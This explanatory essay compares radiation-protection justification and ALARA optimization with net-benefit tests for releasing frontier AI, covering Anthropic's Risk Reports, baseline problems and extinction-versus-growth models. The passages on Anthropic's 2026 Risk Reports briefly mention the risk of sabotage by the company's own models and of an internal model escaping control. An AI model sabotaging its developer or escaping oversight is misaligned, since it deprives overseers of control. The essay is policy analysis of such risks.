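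The document counts low carbon emissions, security of supply and jobs as benefits. It cites a United Nations estimate that nuclear power emits 5.1 to 6.4 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour over its life cycle, and accepts that larger reactors probably emit slightly less than this one. A first project, planned for Wylfa in Wales, could supply up to 1.5 gigawatts and support up to 3,000 skilled jobs on site at the peak of construction. The document gives no price for the electricity because nobody could determine it at that stage.

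The design was unfinished, so the document uses upper bounds for radiation doses. It assumes an average of 10 mSv a year for workers, half the legal limit, and 0.3 mSv a year for the most exposed members of the public, which is the British constraint for a new source. At ICRP's approximate risk factor of 5% per sievert, a year at these doses would carry a risk of fatal cancer of about one in 2,000 for a worker and one in 67,000 for a member of the public. The government expects actual doses to be lower.

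On accidents, it cites a 2017 study that put the possible cost of a large nuclear accident in Britain at tens of billions of pounds, and it describes the reactor's backup systems and the regulators' powers. It concludes that the risk is low but gives no probability or expected loss. On waste, it says the reactor may produce more high-level and intermediate-level waste per unit of energy than existing British designs, and that Britain has no deep disposal site yet. It judges the resulting detriment small and acceptable.

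The document concludes that the benefits outweigh the harms without putting them into a common unit. It calls the climate and economic benefits "significant" and the health detriment "very limited". This is consistent with the guidance, which describes such comparisons as subjective in most cases and notes that methods for converting dose into money are not universally accepted.

The low estimate of harm also depends on other parts of the system. The document can assume that no neighbor will receive more than 0.3 mSv because regulators apply that constraint later, when a company seeks permission to build. Justification is the first step, but in this case it relied on optimization and dose limits to work as intended.

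Defra's public consultation in late 2025 drew 50 responses, 40 of them from individuals. Defra asked whether the practice was new, whether the definition was suitable and whether the application contained enough information, but did not directly ask whether the benefits outweighed the harms. It had expected to consult again on its proposed decision but dropped the plan because it considered the evidence clear and a second round a waste of public money. The decision came out on 13 March 2026, according to the UK Government's *Nuclear justification approved for Rolls Royce small modular reactor* (2026).

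The UK Parliament's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that both Houses had completed their procedure by 13 July, and the decision became law that month. Every speaker in the Lords committee supported it. One peer asked how the cost of the reactor's electricity would compare with other sources. According to Westminster Brief's transcript of the same title (2026), the minister replied that the assessment had considered economic factors, but that the justification process does not determine cost-effectiveness. The government had thus counted the reactor's economic benefits without knowing what its electricity would cost.

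### Toys, cosmetics and body scanners

Standards and laws rule out some practices without weighing benefit against harm in each case. The IAEA's Basic Safety Standards treat deliberately adding radioactive substances to food, drink or cosmetics as unjustified, along with frivolous uses in toys and jewelry. The 2013 Euratom directive, which sets radiation standards for the European Union, contains similar bans. British law prohibits adding radioactive substances to toys or personal ornaments, and importing or exporting such goods or radioactive cosmetics.

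A faintly radioactive bracelet might give its owner a dose far below the British public limit of 1 mSv a year, but it would be just as decorative without the radioactivity. Ionization smoke detectors also expose people at home to a small radioactive source, but many countries allow them because they can save lives.

X-raying people for security is more contentious, because the person exposed gets no medical benefit. The IAEA acknowledges that national authorities are not always clear about when it is justified. In 2011 the European Commission approved body scanners for EU airports only if they did not use X-rays, to avoid putting passengers' health at risk. American airports were then using X-ray scanners that gave roughly 0.1 microsievert or less per scan. At 5% per sievert, that dose implies a risk of at most about one in 200 million. The US authorities withdrew the machines in 2013 because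 of a dispute over privacy software rather than radiation risk. Scanners that use non-ionizing millimeter waves could do much the same job, so an authority that compares alternatives would have a stronger reason to reject X-rays than one that looks only for a net benefit.

Britain allows some X-ray imaging of people for security, mainly in prisons and at ports. The organization that carries it out must either justify each exposure or regularly review the practice and report to the government, at intervals that depend partly on whether the same people are scanned repeatedly. In December 2025 the UK Government's *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation application register* (2013) recorded a request from the Home Office to X-ray the cabs of lorries arriving at ports while the drivers are still inside. Because the Home Office is promoting the practice, the separation rule should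 prevent its minister from deciding the case.

### Justification in medicine

A patient usually accepts radiation for their own health, and a serious illness may be far more dangerous than the dose. ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) therefore advises against dose limits for patients, because such limits would often do more harm than good. Patients' protection then depends on justification and optimization.

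ICRP divides the justification of medical radiation into three levels. *The concepts of justification and optimisation*, a report by the EU-funded consortium PrISMA, relates these levels to European law. The most general level is whether using radiation in medicine does more good than harm, and hardly anyone disputes that it does. At the second level, health authorities and professional bodies decide together whether a particular procedure is justified for a particular purpose, such as a chest X-ray for suspected pneumonia. Their decisions can differ between countries because resources and the prevalence of disease differ. At the third level, the practitioner who would carry out the procedure decides whether an individual patient should have it, after consulting the doctor who requested it and checking whether earlier tests already provide the information.

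The Euratom directive requires a "sufficient net benefit" from medical exposure. Practitioners must consider the benefits to the patient and to society, as well as other techniques that involve less radiation or none. The medical test is stricter than the one for reactors, since a useful scan may be unjustified if an ultrasound would provide the same information. It is also more flexible, because in Britain a clinician may use a type of procedure that the government has not justified if a particular patient needs it.

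These individual decisions often go wrong. *Unjustified CT examinations in young patients* (Oikarinen et al., 2009) reviewed 200 CT scans of people under 35 at a Finnish hospital and judged about 30% unjustified. Magnetic resonance imaging, which uses no ionizing radiation, could have replaced many of those scans. The sample came from one hospital and covered selected types of scan, so the figure is not a national rate. But it does show that doctors can order a generally justified procedure for many patients who should not have it.

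### The American approach

The United States has no general equivalent of the British procedure. Its main radiation protection regulation contains dose limits and, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completes the change it proposed in 2026, an ALARA requirement. The regulation does not require the NRC to find that each type of practice does more good than harm. Congress largely settled that question for nuclear power in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which made developing peaceful nuclear energy national policy. The NRC still says its work includes "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society".

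Parts of a justification test appear elsewhere in American law. Under the 1954 act, a commercial reactor must serve "a useful purpose" in proportion to the nuclear material it uses. Before licensing one, the commission prepares an environmental review that considers costs, benefits and alternatives. The comparison with alternatives goes further than Britain requires, though the review covers one project rather than a type of practice. The exemption that lets people own luminous products containing radioactive material without a license does not cover toys, adornments or frivolous uses. Presidential guidance to federal agencies from 1987 says that workers should not receive radiation unless the activity is expected to bring an overall benefit, which is close to ICRP's principle.

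### How much the test decides

Critics can argue that justification rarely stops anything important. Britain approved the Nuclear Industry Association's applications for the AP1000, the EPR and the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The association later applied for a lead-cooled fast reactor, and the update log of the UK Government's application register showed no decision by December 2025. A defender could reply that this record leaves out proposals that companies abandoned or never made because they expected a refusal. Companies may well have done this with consumer products, where the bans are explicit.

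The justification test is less convincing for reactors. The government assumes that a reactor will comply with the dose constraint and dose limits, so the expected harm is always small, and it counts the goals of its own energy policy as benefits. To refuse a reactor that could meet every safety rule, it would have to conclude that the policy was mistaken or that accidents and waste outweighed the benefits.

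The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) proposed shortening the justification process. According to Truman's *Rolls‑Royce SMR receives positive justification decision*, it recommended that the environment secretary declare all light-water reactors using low-enriched uranium oxide fuel justified, and that planning permission or a site license count as justification for other nuclear installations. The government agreed with the aim and plans a single application for all light-water reactors, followed by a simpler route for other types. It has not ruled out changing the law. Before the final report, Stop Sizewell C, which campaigns against a new power station in Suffolk, objected in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that the taskforce was treating political opinions about the benefits of nuclear power as facts. The group argued that justification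 exists partly to examine such claims.

The taskforce has a point about duplication, since the Rolls-Royce design uses the same basic technology and fuel as reactors that Britain had already justified. About a fifth of respondents to Defra's consultation thought it was an existing practice, which would have needed no new decision. Defra disagreed because no small modular reactor was operating in Britain and the design differed from larger reactors. The guidance's most precise test is whether benefits and harms are "broadly similar", so officials have considerable freedom to decide what counts as a new practice.

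How broadly a class of practice is defined affects what the government examines. A broad class can allow a design with unusual waste or accident risks to be covered by a decision based on better designs. If the class is narrow, officials repeat much the same work for each design and may never consider together the effects that build up across many designs. In the Rolls-Royce decision, Defra did consider several reactors on one site, and found that they would simply scale up the benefits and harms of a single reactor. It left local effects to the planning and environmental authorities. Conditions can keep a broad class from covering cases that the government did not consider, but only if someone notices that those cases are different.

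People disagree most deeply about the benefits themselves. Dobney, González and colleagues argue in *Ethical, Legal, Social, and Epistemological Considerations of Radiation Exposure* (2023) that people who agree on all the science may still disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, because they value security, nature or future generations differently. Experts therefore cannot settle justification on their own, and the people who may bear the risk should take part in the decision. Dobney and colleagues think a joint evaluation is possible for energy and medicine, since nobody opposes either as such, but not for nuclear weapons, where people disagree about the purpose as well as the means.

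In Britain, an elected minister makes the decision and Parliament must approve it. This makes somebody accountable for a judgment that no calculation can settle. But the minister, the environment secretary, belongs to the same government as the energy secretary, and that government presents the Rolls-Royce decision as aligned with its plan to speed up advanced nuclear power. Defra's consultation excluded wider nuclear policy, so opponents had little opportunity to dispute the main benefit. The Scottish Government opposes new fission power stations, but the decision still covers Scotland because nuclear energy policy is reserved to the government in London. Scotland keeps its own planning and environmental powers.

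## Net-benefit tests for deploying frontier AI

No government appears to require an official finding that a frontier model will do more good than harm before a company releases it. The closest counterpart to the British justification decision is a developer's judgment of its own models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether and why it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". Anthropic introduced the reports in February 2026, in the same revision that dropped its promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did.

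This duty is looser than the British one, which prohibits a practice unless its benefits outweigh the health detriment. Anthropic has to give its reasoning, but the policy doesn't specify how large the benefits must be or what happens if they are too small. A Risk Report also covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use, so a single judgment applies to many different deployments.

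### Anthropic's determinations in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 rates four catastrophic risks. Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its own models and the risk of them helping small groups make known types of chemical or biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from novel weapons low but with substantial uncertainty.

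As benefits, Anthropic counted only those that depend on its being a leading AI company, beyond what the industry would provide anyway. It argued that its position lets it direct AI toward uses such as medicine and education. It also claimed to make safety methods cheap enough for competitors to copy, and to inform governments and the public with more credibility than an outsider would have. It gave a few figures, such as discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and more than 10,000 scientists who had used its research tools in the previous 28 days. None of these figures measures how much anyone benefited, and Anthropic did not add them up or compare them with the expected harm. It concluded that its development and deployment to date pass a "societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

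The British government counted the electricity that a reactor would produce, whereas the main benefit Anthropic counts is its own place in the industry and what it intends to do with it. This is strict in one respect, because it leaves out most of what ordinary users gain from the models, which a competitor might have supplied. But it also treats the company's commercial success as a public good. Anthropic acknowledges that working at the frontier may speed up AI development elsewhere, for example when competitors train on its models' outputs. It describes such effects as hard to quantify and treats them as a caveat to its conclusion. The main benefit and a major drawback therefore both come from working at the frontier, and Anthropic does not estimate the size of either in its report.

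Anthropic argues that the benefits do not have to be large because the risks are low. It expects its case to depend more on the benefits section if risks rise. The argument is sound only if a low probability of harm also means a low expected harm, and some of Anthropic's later figures cast doubt on this.

In August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic broke the risk of a novel biological weapon into steps. It put the chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1–10%, the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Its high-end estimate for the whole sequence was one in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year. It said a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thought a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19.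 As an illustration, if AI raised the high-end estimate by a tenth, to 0.22% a year, the added expected damage would be about a fifth of the COVID-19 figure, or tens of billions of dollars a year. The benefits could well exceed that, but somebody would have to estimate them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 reached the same conclusion as the February report, although the company was less confident about several risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's list of benefits was longer than in February and included the delayed and restricted release of Mythos Preview, a refusal to support certain military and surveillance uses, support for state safety laws, and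 research on alignment and model welfare. Most of these items again concern the company's conduct. Several, such as strong safeguards and a delayed release, reduce a risk that Anthropic's own models create, so a net-benefit test should subtract them from the harm and not count them again as benefits.

The August report also covered Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than the best one Anthropic sells. Axios reported that staff use it heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company has no plans to release it. Outsiders could suffer if somebody stole the model or it escaped control, but they benefit only indirectly, through whatever Anthropic later makes with it. A net-benefit test of Model 2 alone would depend almost entirely on those indirect benefits.

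Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes security specialists who used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. An analyst could try to value these results, but it would be harder to estimate how many of the flaws attackers would have exploited and how much a faster report improves the response to an outbreak.

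Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board and whose members cannot directly hold company stock.

### Benefits in other developers' frameworks

Other large developers have mentioned benefits without making them a condition of release. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* committed the company to considering both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and deploy advanced AI, but its thresholds concerned only harm. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, and would withhold one that gave significant help toward such a scenario, until safeguards had reduced the risk.

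Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group assesses whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has treated benefits mainly as a consideration in choosing safeguards, which have to balance lower risk against access and innovation.

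Under rules like these, a model that stays below the harm thresholds can go on sale however little good it does. In the terms of radiation protection, the rules include limits and some optimization but no justification. Equivalent rules for radiation would allow the faintly radioactive bracelet, because its dose is far below the public limit. The lack of a justification requirement may matter little for models that millions of people pay to use, since their willingness to pay is some evidence of a benefit. It matters more for a release meant mainly to keep up with a competitor.

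Whether developers should add a net-benefit test depends on three assumptions, each open to challenge: that the test uses the right baseline, that benefits and catastrophes can be measured on one scale, and that whoever compares them is fit to judge.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as the risk already posed by rival models. A developer that relies on this measure argues that its release changes little because others already offer similar capabilities. If that is true, withholding the model would lose its benefits without making anyone much safer. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

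Several developers have left room for this argument. Meta's threshold includes the word "uniquely", which requires a comparison with other tools. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, say so publicly, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors, analyze the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic did not depend on this procedure in either 2026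 report because it rated the risks low.

The result of a net-benefit test can depend heavily on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Five companies have equally capable models, and a catastrophe made possible by such models would kill 10 million people. The first release raises the annual chance of the catastrophe by one in 5,000, which is 2,000 expected deaths a year. Each later release adds only one in 20,000, or 500 expected deaths a year, because criminals who already have one capable model gain little from another. Each model also saves 600 lives a year, for instance through better medicine.

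| What the test compares | Added expected deaths per year | Lives saved per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release, when no rival has released | 2,000 | 600 | Fails |
| One release, when four rivals have released | 500 | 600 | Passes |
| All five releases, compared with none | 4,000 | 3,000 | Fails |

The first two rows describe the same model and differ only in what the other companies do. Once all five models are on the market, each company can correctly calculate that its own model does more good than harm, even though the five together do more harm than good.

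Benefits need the same baseline as harms. If the first four models already provide most of the medical advances, the fifth might save only 100 more lives, and it would then fail the test even if we counted only the risk it adds to that of its rivals. A company can justify almost anything if it counts only the risk it adds but takes credit for benefits its rivals already provide. Anthropic avoided this mistake in February by counting only benefits beyond those of the industry.

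Radiation protection can mostly set aside the doses that other sources deliver, because under the linear no-threshold model they don't change the risk that an operator's own source adds. AI risks overlap in ways that doses do not, so a net-benefit test for an AI system has to consider the risk that already exists without it, and a developer who argues from marginal risk is not always making an excuse.

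The right baseline seems to depend on what the decider can control. A single company can't withdraw its rivals' models, so the second row is relevant to its own choice as long as the rivals' conduct is fixed. Often it isn't, because a release can push rivals to move faster. A government with authority over all five companies can choose between the situations in the third row, so it has no reason to accept four risky releases as given. Anthropic partly concedes this point by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

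### Weighing economic growth against extinction

A net-benefit test for advanced AI may have to compare higher incomes with a chance that everyone dies. The economist Charles Jones worked out one way to do so in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by a rate g each year but also carries an annual probability δ of human extinction. Society chooses how many years, T, to go on using it before stopping for good. It wants to maximize the chance of survival multiplied by the well-being, u, that people get from their consumption:

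maximize e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT)

Continuing for another year is worthwhile as long as the gain from growth exceeds the expected loss from extinction. The best moment to stop is when the two are equal:

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States today it is about 6, since estimates of what people pay to avoid fatal risks imply that a year of life is worth roughly $250,000, and average consumption is around $40,000. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, society should start using it only if the annual risk of extinction were below 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7%, so at a risk of 2% a year it should never start.

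If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, society should start using AI, and how long it should continue depends on its risk aversion (γ). When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Society then uses AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, and society stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. When γ is 3, it stops after less than two and a half years, with a total risk of about 2%.

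Jones also considered a single gamble, in which humanity either goes extinct at once or enjoys faster growth from then on. The highest acceptable risk is then

cut-off risk = 1 − (lifetime well-being without AI / lifetime well-being with AI)

The table applies this formula with illustrative inputs of 2% annual growth without AI, 10% annual growth with it, a 1% annual death rate, and a further 1% annual discount on future well-being.

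| Risk aversion (γ) | Cut-off with 10% growth | Cut-off with unlimited consumption | Cut-off with 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | Any risk short of certainty | 59% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling. People in rich countries are already fairly close to it, so even unlimited wealth would not justify much risk of death. But if AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise above 25% at every level of risk aversion in the table, because the benefit and the harm would both be measured in years of life.

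So the assumption that benefits and catastrophes can be measured on the same scale holds fairly well for medical benefits but poorly for income. If growth were the only benefit and γ were 2, the median risk of 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey would be almost exactly at the cut-off, and the mean of 16.2% would be far above it. If AI also halved the death rate, both risks would be acceptable. Economists disagree about the value of γ, and nobody knows whether AI will halve the death rate, so we can't use the model to settle whether to proceed. It is mainly useful for working out what someone who favors proceeding has to believe.

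The table also counts only people alive at the time of the gamble. Somebody who values later generations would consider extinction a much greater loss and accept far less risk, unless AI also protected humanity from other dangers. In the model, society also can't wait, learn more or pay for safety.

Later work relaxes these assumptions. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that learns about a technology's dangers while gradually adopting it. They find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a more promising technology more slowly, because a disaster would destroy more. They also find that companies adopt too fast when they don't bear all the damage they cause. By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster growth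 can shorten the dangerous period and lower the total risk, if societies spend more on safety as they become richer. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk is often worthwhile, even with no weight on future generations.

All of these models concern society's decision about AI as a whole. To apply them to one release, a company would need to know how much that release changes risk and growth, and neither figure exists.

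### Who should make the comparison

Developers have a good claim to judge their own models because they know the most about them. They have the test results, misuse records and safeguard details, some of which would be dangerous to publish. They can also act quickly. Britain took 20 months to decide on the Rolls-Royce reactor application, long enough for a frontier model to be released, overtaken and withdrawn. A government could also make worse errors than a company, for example by blocking a valuable model for political reasons or approving a dangerous one for military reasons. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns against overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power.

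But the company that knows the most also has the most to gain. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November 2026 by selling shares to the public at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, Hiscott and Hendrycks's organization, the Center for AI Safety, had publicized a statement about the company's risk-taking, and the statement now has more than 1,000 signatories. A finding that Anthropic's work did more harm than good would have been extremely expensive for the company. Mowshowitz sees merit on both sides of the August determination but says Anthropic obviously can't be objective about it. British law does not let a minister who promotes a practice decide whether it is justified, and the same rule would bar any AI company from deciding whether deploying its own models is justified.

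The evidence a company chooses to rely on may also be less reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic based its February judgment on automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models. The staff surveyed were not independent of the company, though they may well have been the best-informed people in the world.

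Anthropic also writes the rules it applies. It issued Version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, so the test changed four times in under five months. Some changes added checks. Anthropic's policy history (2026) records that in April the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May the company revised its threshold for novel weapons to follow the threat more closely. Mowshowitz finds the new wording narrower and expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold its model has crossed if the crossing seems harmless. Frequent revision is defensible when the technology changes this fast, but it would be easier to trust if someone other than the company had to approve it.

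A public body could also solve the baseline problem, which no company can solve alone. In the example of the five companies, only someone with authority over all of them can ask whether the five releases together do more good than harm. Anthropic largely accepts this. In its policy, it suggests that third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate, and it wants governments to be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. These proposals would let a public body refuse a model whose risk is unacceptable, but would not require it to judge whether the benefits of a less dangerous model are worth the risk.

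The nuclear procedure offers a workable division of labor, in which the applicant supplies the evidence and the minister decides. For AI, a developer would estimate the benefits and harms of a class of deployment, such as open-weight release above a given capability, and a public authority would rule on the whole class, so that each new version of a model would not need a separate ruling. But the authority would need staff able to find flaws in developers' evidence, and it would have to revisit its classes much more often than Britain does for reactors. It would also need independence from any ministry that wants its country to win an AI race, which may be hard to secure.

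### Banned uses in the EU AI Act

The European Union bans some uses of AI by type, much as radiation law bans radioactive toys. Article 5 of the EU AI Act originally listed eight prohibited practices, and the bans have applied since February 2025. They cover harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, and social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, or use biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation. Article 5 also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality, inferring emotions at work or in schools, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual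 turnover, whichever is higher.

As with radioactive toys and cosmetics, lawmakers decided in advance, and a company can't escape a ban by showing that its product would do more good than harm. In both systems, whether a use is legal also depends on its purpose. A smoke detector may contain a radioactive source that would be illegal in a bracelet, and an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons but not to check whether staff are enthusiastic.

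Radiation authorities reject the bracelet because its benefit is trivial, whereas the EU banned the practices in Article 5 mainly because they violate people's rights, even though police forces and employers might gain a good deal from some of them. A large enough benefit would justify a small dose of radiation, but most of these bans apply however large the benefit. Live facial recognition comes closest to ordinary justification. Police may use it to search for a missing person, prevent a terrorist attack or find a suspect in a serious crime, but they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, which must find the use necessary and proportionate. This resembles the way a doctor justifies a medical scan for each patient.

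Article 5 of the EU AI Act has little bearing on whether to release a frontier model. It prohibits certain uses of AI and some products built for those uses, and none of its eight bans concerns a model's general capabilities or the chance that it causes a catastrophe. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but not to show that the model has any benefit.

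## Optimization of radiation doses and the dispute over what is reasonable

Once a government has accepted a practice as justified, operators and regulators use optimization to decide how much protection is enough. Before a crew repairs a contaminated pump, for example, planners might rehearse the job to shorten it, hang lead blankets over nearby pipes, flush out radioactive deposits or send in a robot. They estimate what each measure would cost and how much it would reduce the dose, carry out the best combination, and compare the results with the plan. They also have to count any dose that a measure adds. Workers receive some radiation while hanging the lead, and a respirator that keeps radioactive dust out of the lungs can increase the dose from gamma rays by slowing its wearer down.

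Optimizing radiation doses means reducing them until the next reduction is no longer worth the money, time or other risks it involves. An operator required to minimize doses could never stop, because another layer of lead would nearly always reduce them a little further. The word "reasonably" in "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) is supposed to provide the stopping point, and most of the current dispute is about whether it does so in practice.

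### Putting a price on collective dose

ICRP's original method for finding the stopping point was cost-benefit analysis. For each option, the planner adds the cost of protection to the money value of the collective dose that remains:

total cost = cost of protection + (value of avoiding one person-rem × remaining person-rem)

The best option has the lowest total, so the operator keeps adding protection as long as avoiding another person-rem costs less than the value placed on avoiding it.

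Suppose a job would give a group of workers a collective dose of 45 person-rem. One shield costs $100,000 and averts 30 person-rem, or $3,333 per person-rem. A second shield costs another $100,000 but averts only 10 more, or $10,000 per person-rem. The table shows the total cost of each option at the two dollar values per person-rem the NRC has used since the 1990s, and at double those values.

| Value of avoiding one person-rem | No shield | One shield | Two shields | Lowest total |
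|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 | $210,000 | No shield |
| $2,000, doubled to $4,000 | $180,000 | $160,000 | $220,000 | One shield |
| $5,200 | $234,000 | $178,000 | $226,000 | One shield |
| $5,200, doubled to $10,400 | $468,000 | $256,000 | $252,000 | Two shields |

The doubled values apply a "disproportion factor" of 2, so an operator may refuse a measure only if it costs more than twice its benefit. At $5,200, this is just enough to make the second shield compulsory, since twice its benefit is $104,000. Someone trying to minimize the dose would buy both shields at any of these values, and would then spend another $100,000 on a third that averted 3 person-rem.

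The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted $2,000 in 1995 and now uses $5,200 in 2014 dollars, according to its July 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*. The agency multiplies the risk of a fatal cancer per rem by the value of a statistical life, which it derives from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. A risk of about 0.058% per rem and a value of about $9 million give roughly $5,200. In 1995 the agency valued a life at about $3 million. The verdict on the first shield therefore changed mainly because regulators raised the value they place on a life, rather than because of new evidence about radiation.

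### Constraints and the move toward judgment

The totals in the table are the same whether 45 workers receive 1 rem each or a single welder receives 4 of the 45 person-rem. But if the employer has set a constraint of 1 rem per worker for the job, the welder's dose rules out the plan without a shield, even if a person-rem is valued at $2,000.

A constraint is less rigid than a dose limit. An operator whose doses exceed it normally has to find out why and improve the plan, but has not necessarily broken the law. For many facilities, the NRC has long applied a constraint of 10 millirem (0.1 mSv) a year to the dose that a neighbor could receive from the facility's releases into the air. A facility that exceeds it must report this and take corrective action. A constraint is also not a target, since a plan that satisfies it may still leave out a cheap and useful measure.

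ICRP gradually gave less weight to formal cost-benefit analysis, partly because collective dose does not show how doses are distributed. Its 2006 report on optimization, Publication 101, suggested breaking the collective dose down by who receives it, when and in what amounts. Some consequences are also hard to price. A family's decision about whether to return to a village after a nuclear accident may depend on the local school, the family's farm and its trust in the authorities, as well as the dose.

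Publication 101 therefore recommended consulting the people affected, and treated calculation as one of several aids to judgment. ICRP came to describe optimization as a "frame of mind" in which people keep asking whether they have done all that is reasonable. This is sensible for decisions that involve more than money and dose, but it makes it harder for an operator to know when to stop reducing doses, or for an inspector to show that the operator stopped too soon.

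### Gross disproportion in British law

A British court defined what is reasonable before ICRP had a system of optimization. The Court of Appeal did so in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. The law excused a mine owner who could show that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the accident, and the Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up all its roads. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and could avoid liability only by showing that this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this for the road that collapsed.

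The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended a similar duty to employers in general and left them with the burden of proof. Engineers call the duty ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". British nuclear regulators treat it as practically the same as ALARA. But it is stricter than the cost-benefit rule in the first and third rows of the table, because an employer may have to pay for a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth.

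The law doesn't specify how far the cost of a safety measure must exceed its benefit before an operator can reject it. For a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested about 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. Nuclear inspectors have used these figures as a starting point. An operator usually satisfies the duty by following established good practice, and detailed comparisons of cost and benefit are mostly for new or disputed measures.

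Favoring safety in this way makes sense because estimates of risk are uncertain and the company that would save the money is usually not the one that would suffer the harm. But if a life is valued at $9 million, a factor of 10 could oblige an operator to spend up to $90 million to prevent one expected death, and a hospital could probably save far more lives with the same money.

### Worker doses and costs under ALARA

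While the American nuclear industry was applying ALARA, the average annual collective dose to workers fell from more than 700 person-rem per power reactor in the early 1980s to less than 100 in recent years, according to the NRC's annual exposure reports. If the linear no-threshold model (LNT) is correct, a reduction of 600 person-rem a year prevents about 0.3 fatal cancers a year at each reactor. At $5,200 per person-rem, that reduction is worth about $3.1 million a year per reactor.

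ALARA probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. Repairs and modifications after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had pushed doses up in the early 1980s. Later, operators had more reliable fuel, better control of cooling-water chemistry, and shorter refueling shutdowns. Most of the reduction also came before the NRC's 1991 rules turned ALARA from advice into a requirement. Operators were already trying to reduce doses by then, though partly because they expected regulators to want it.

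The evidence on costs is weaker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that companies differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a person-rem, and that their own benchmarks are generally well above $5,200. It takes this as a sign that ALARA no longer has a stopping point. That may be right, particularly where a company spends the money to avoid an argument with an inspector, but companies can also have business reasons to spend more than $5,200. A skilled welder who reaches the company's own dose ceiling halfway through a shutdown has to be replaced, and a delay at a large reactor can cost more than a million dollars a day.

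### The American campaign against ALARA

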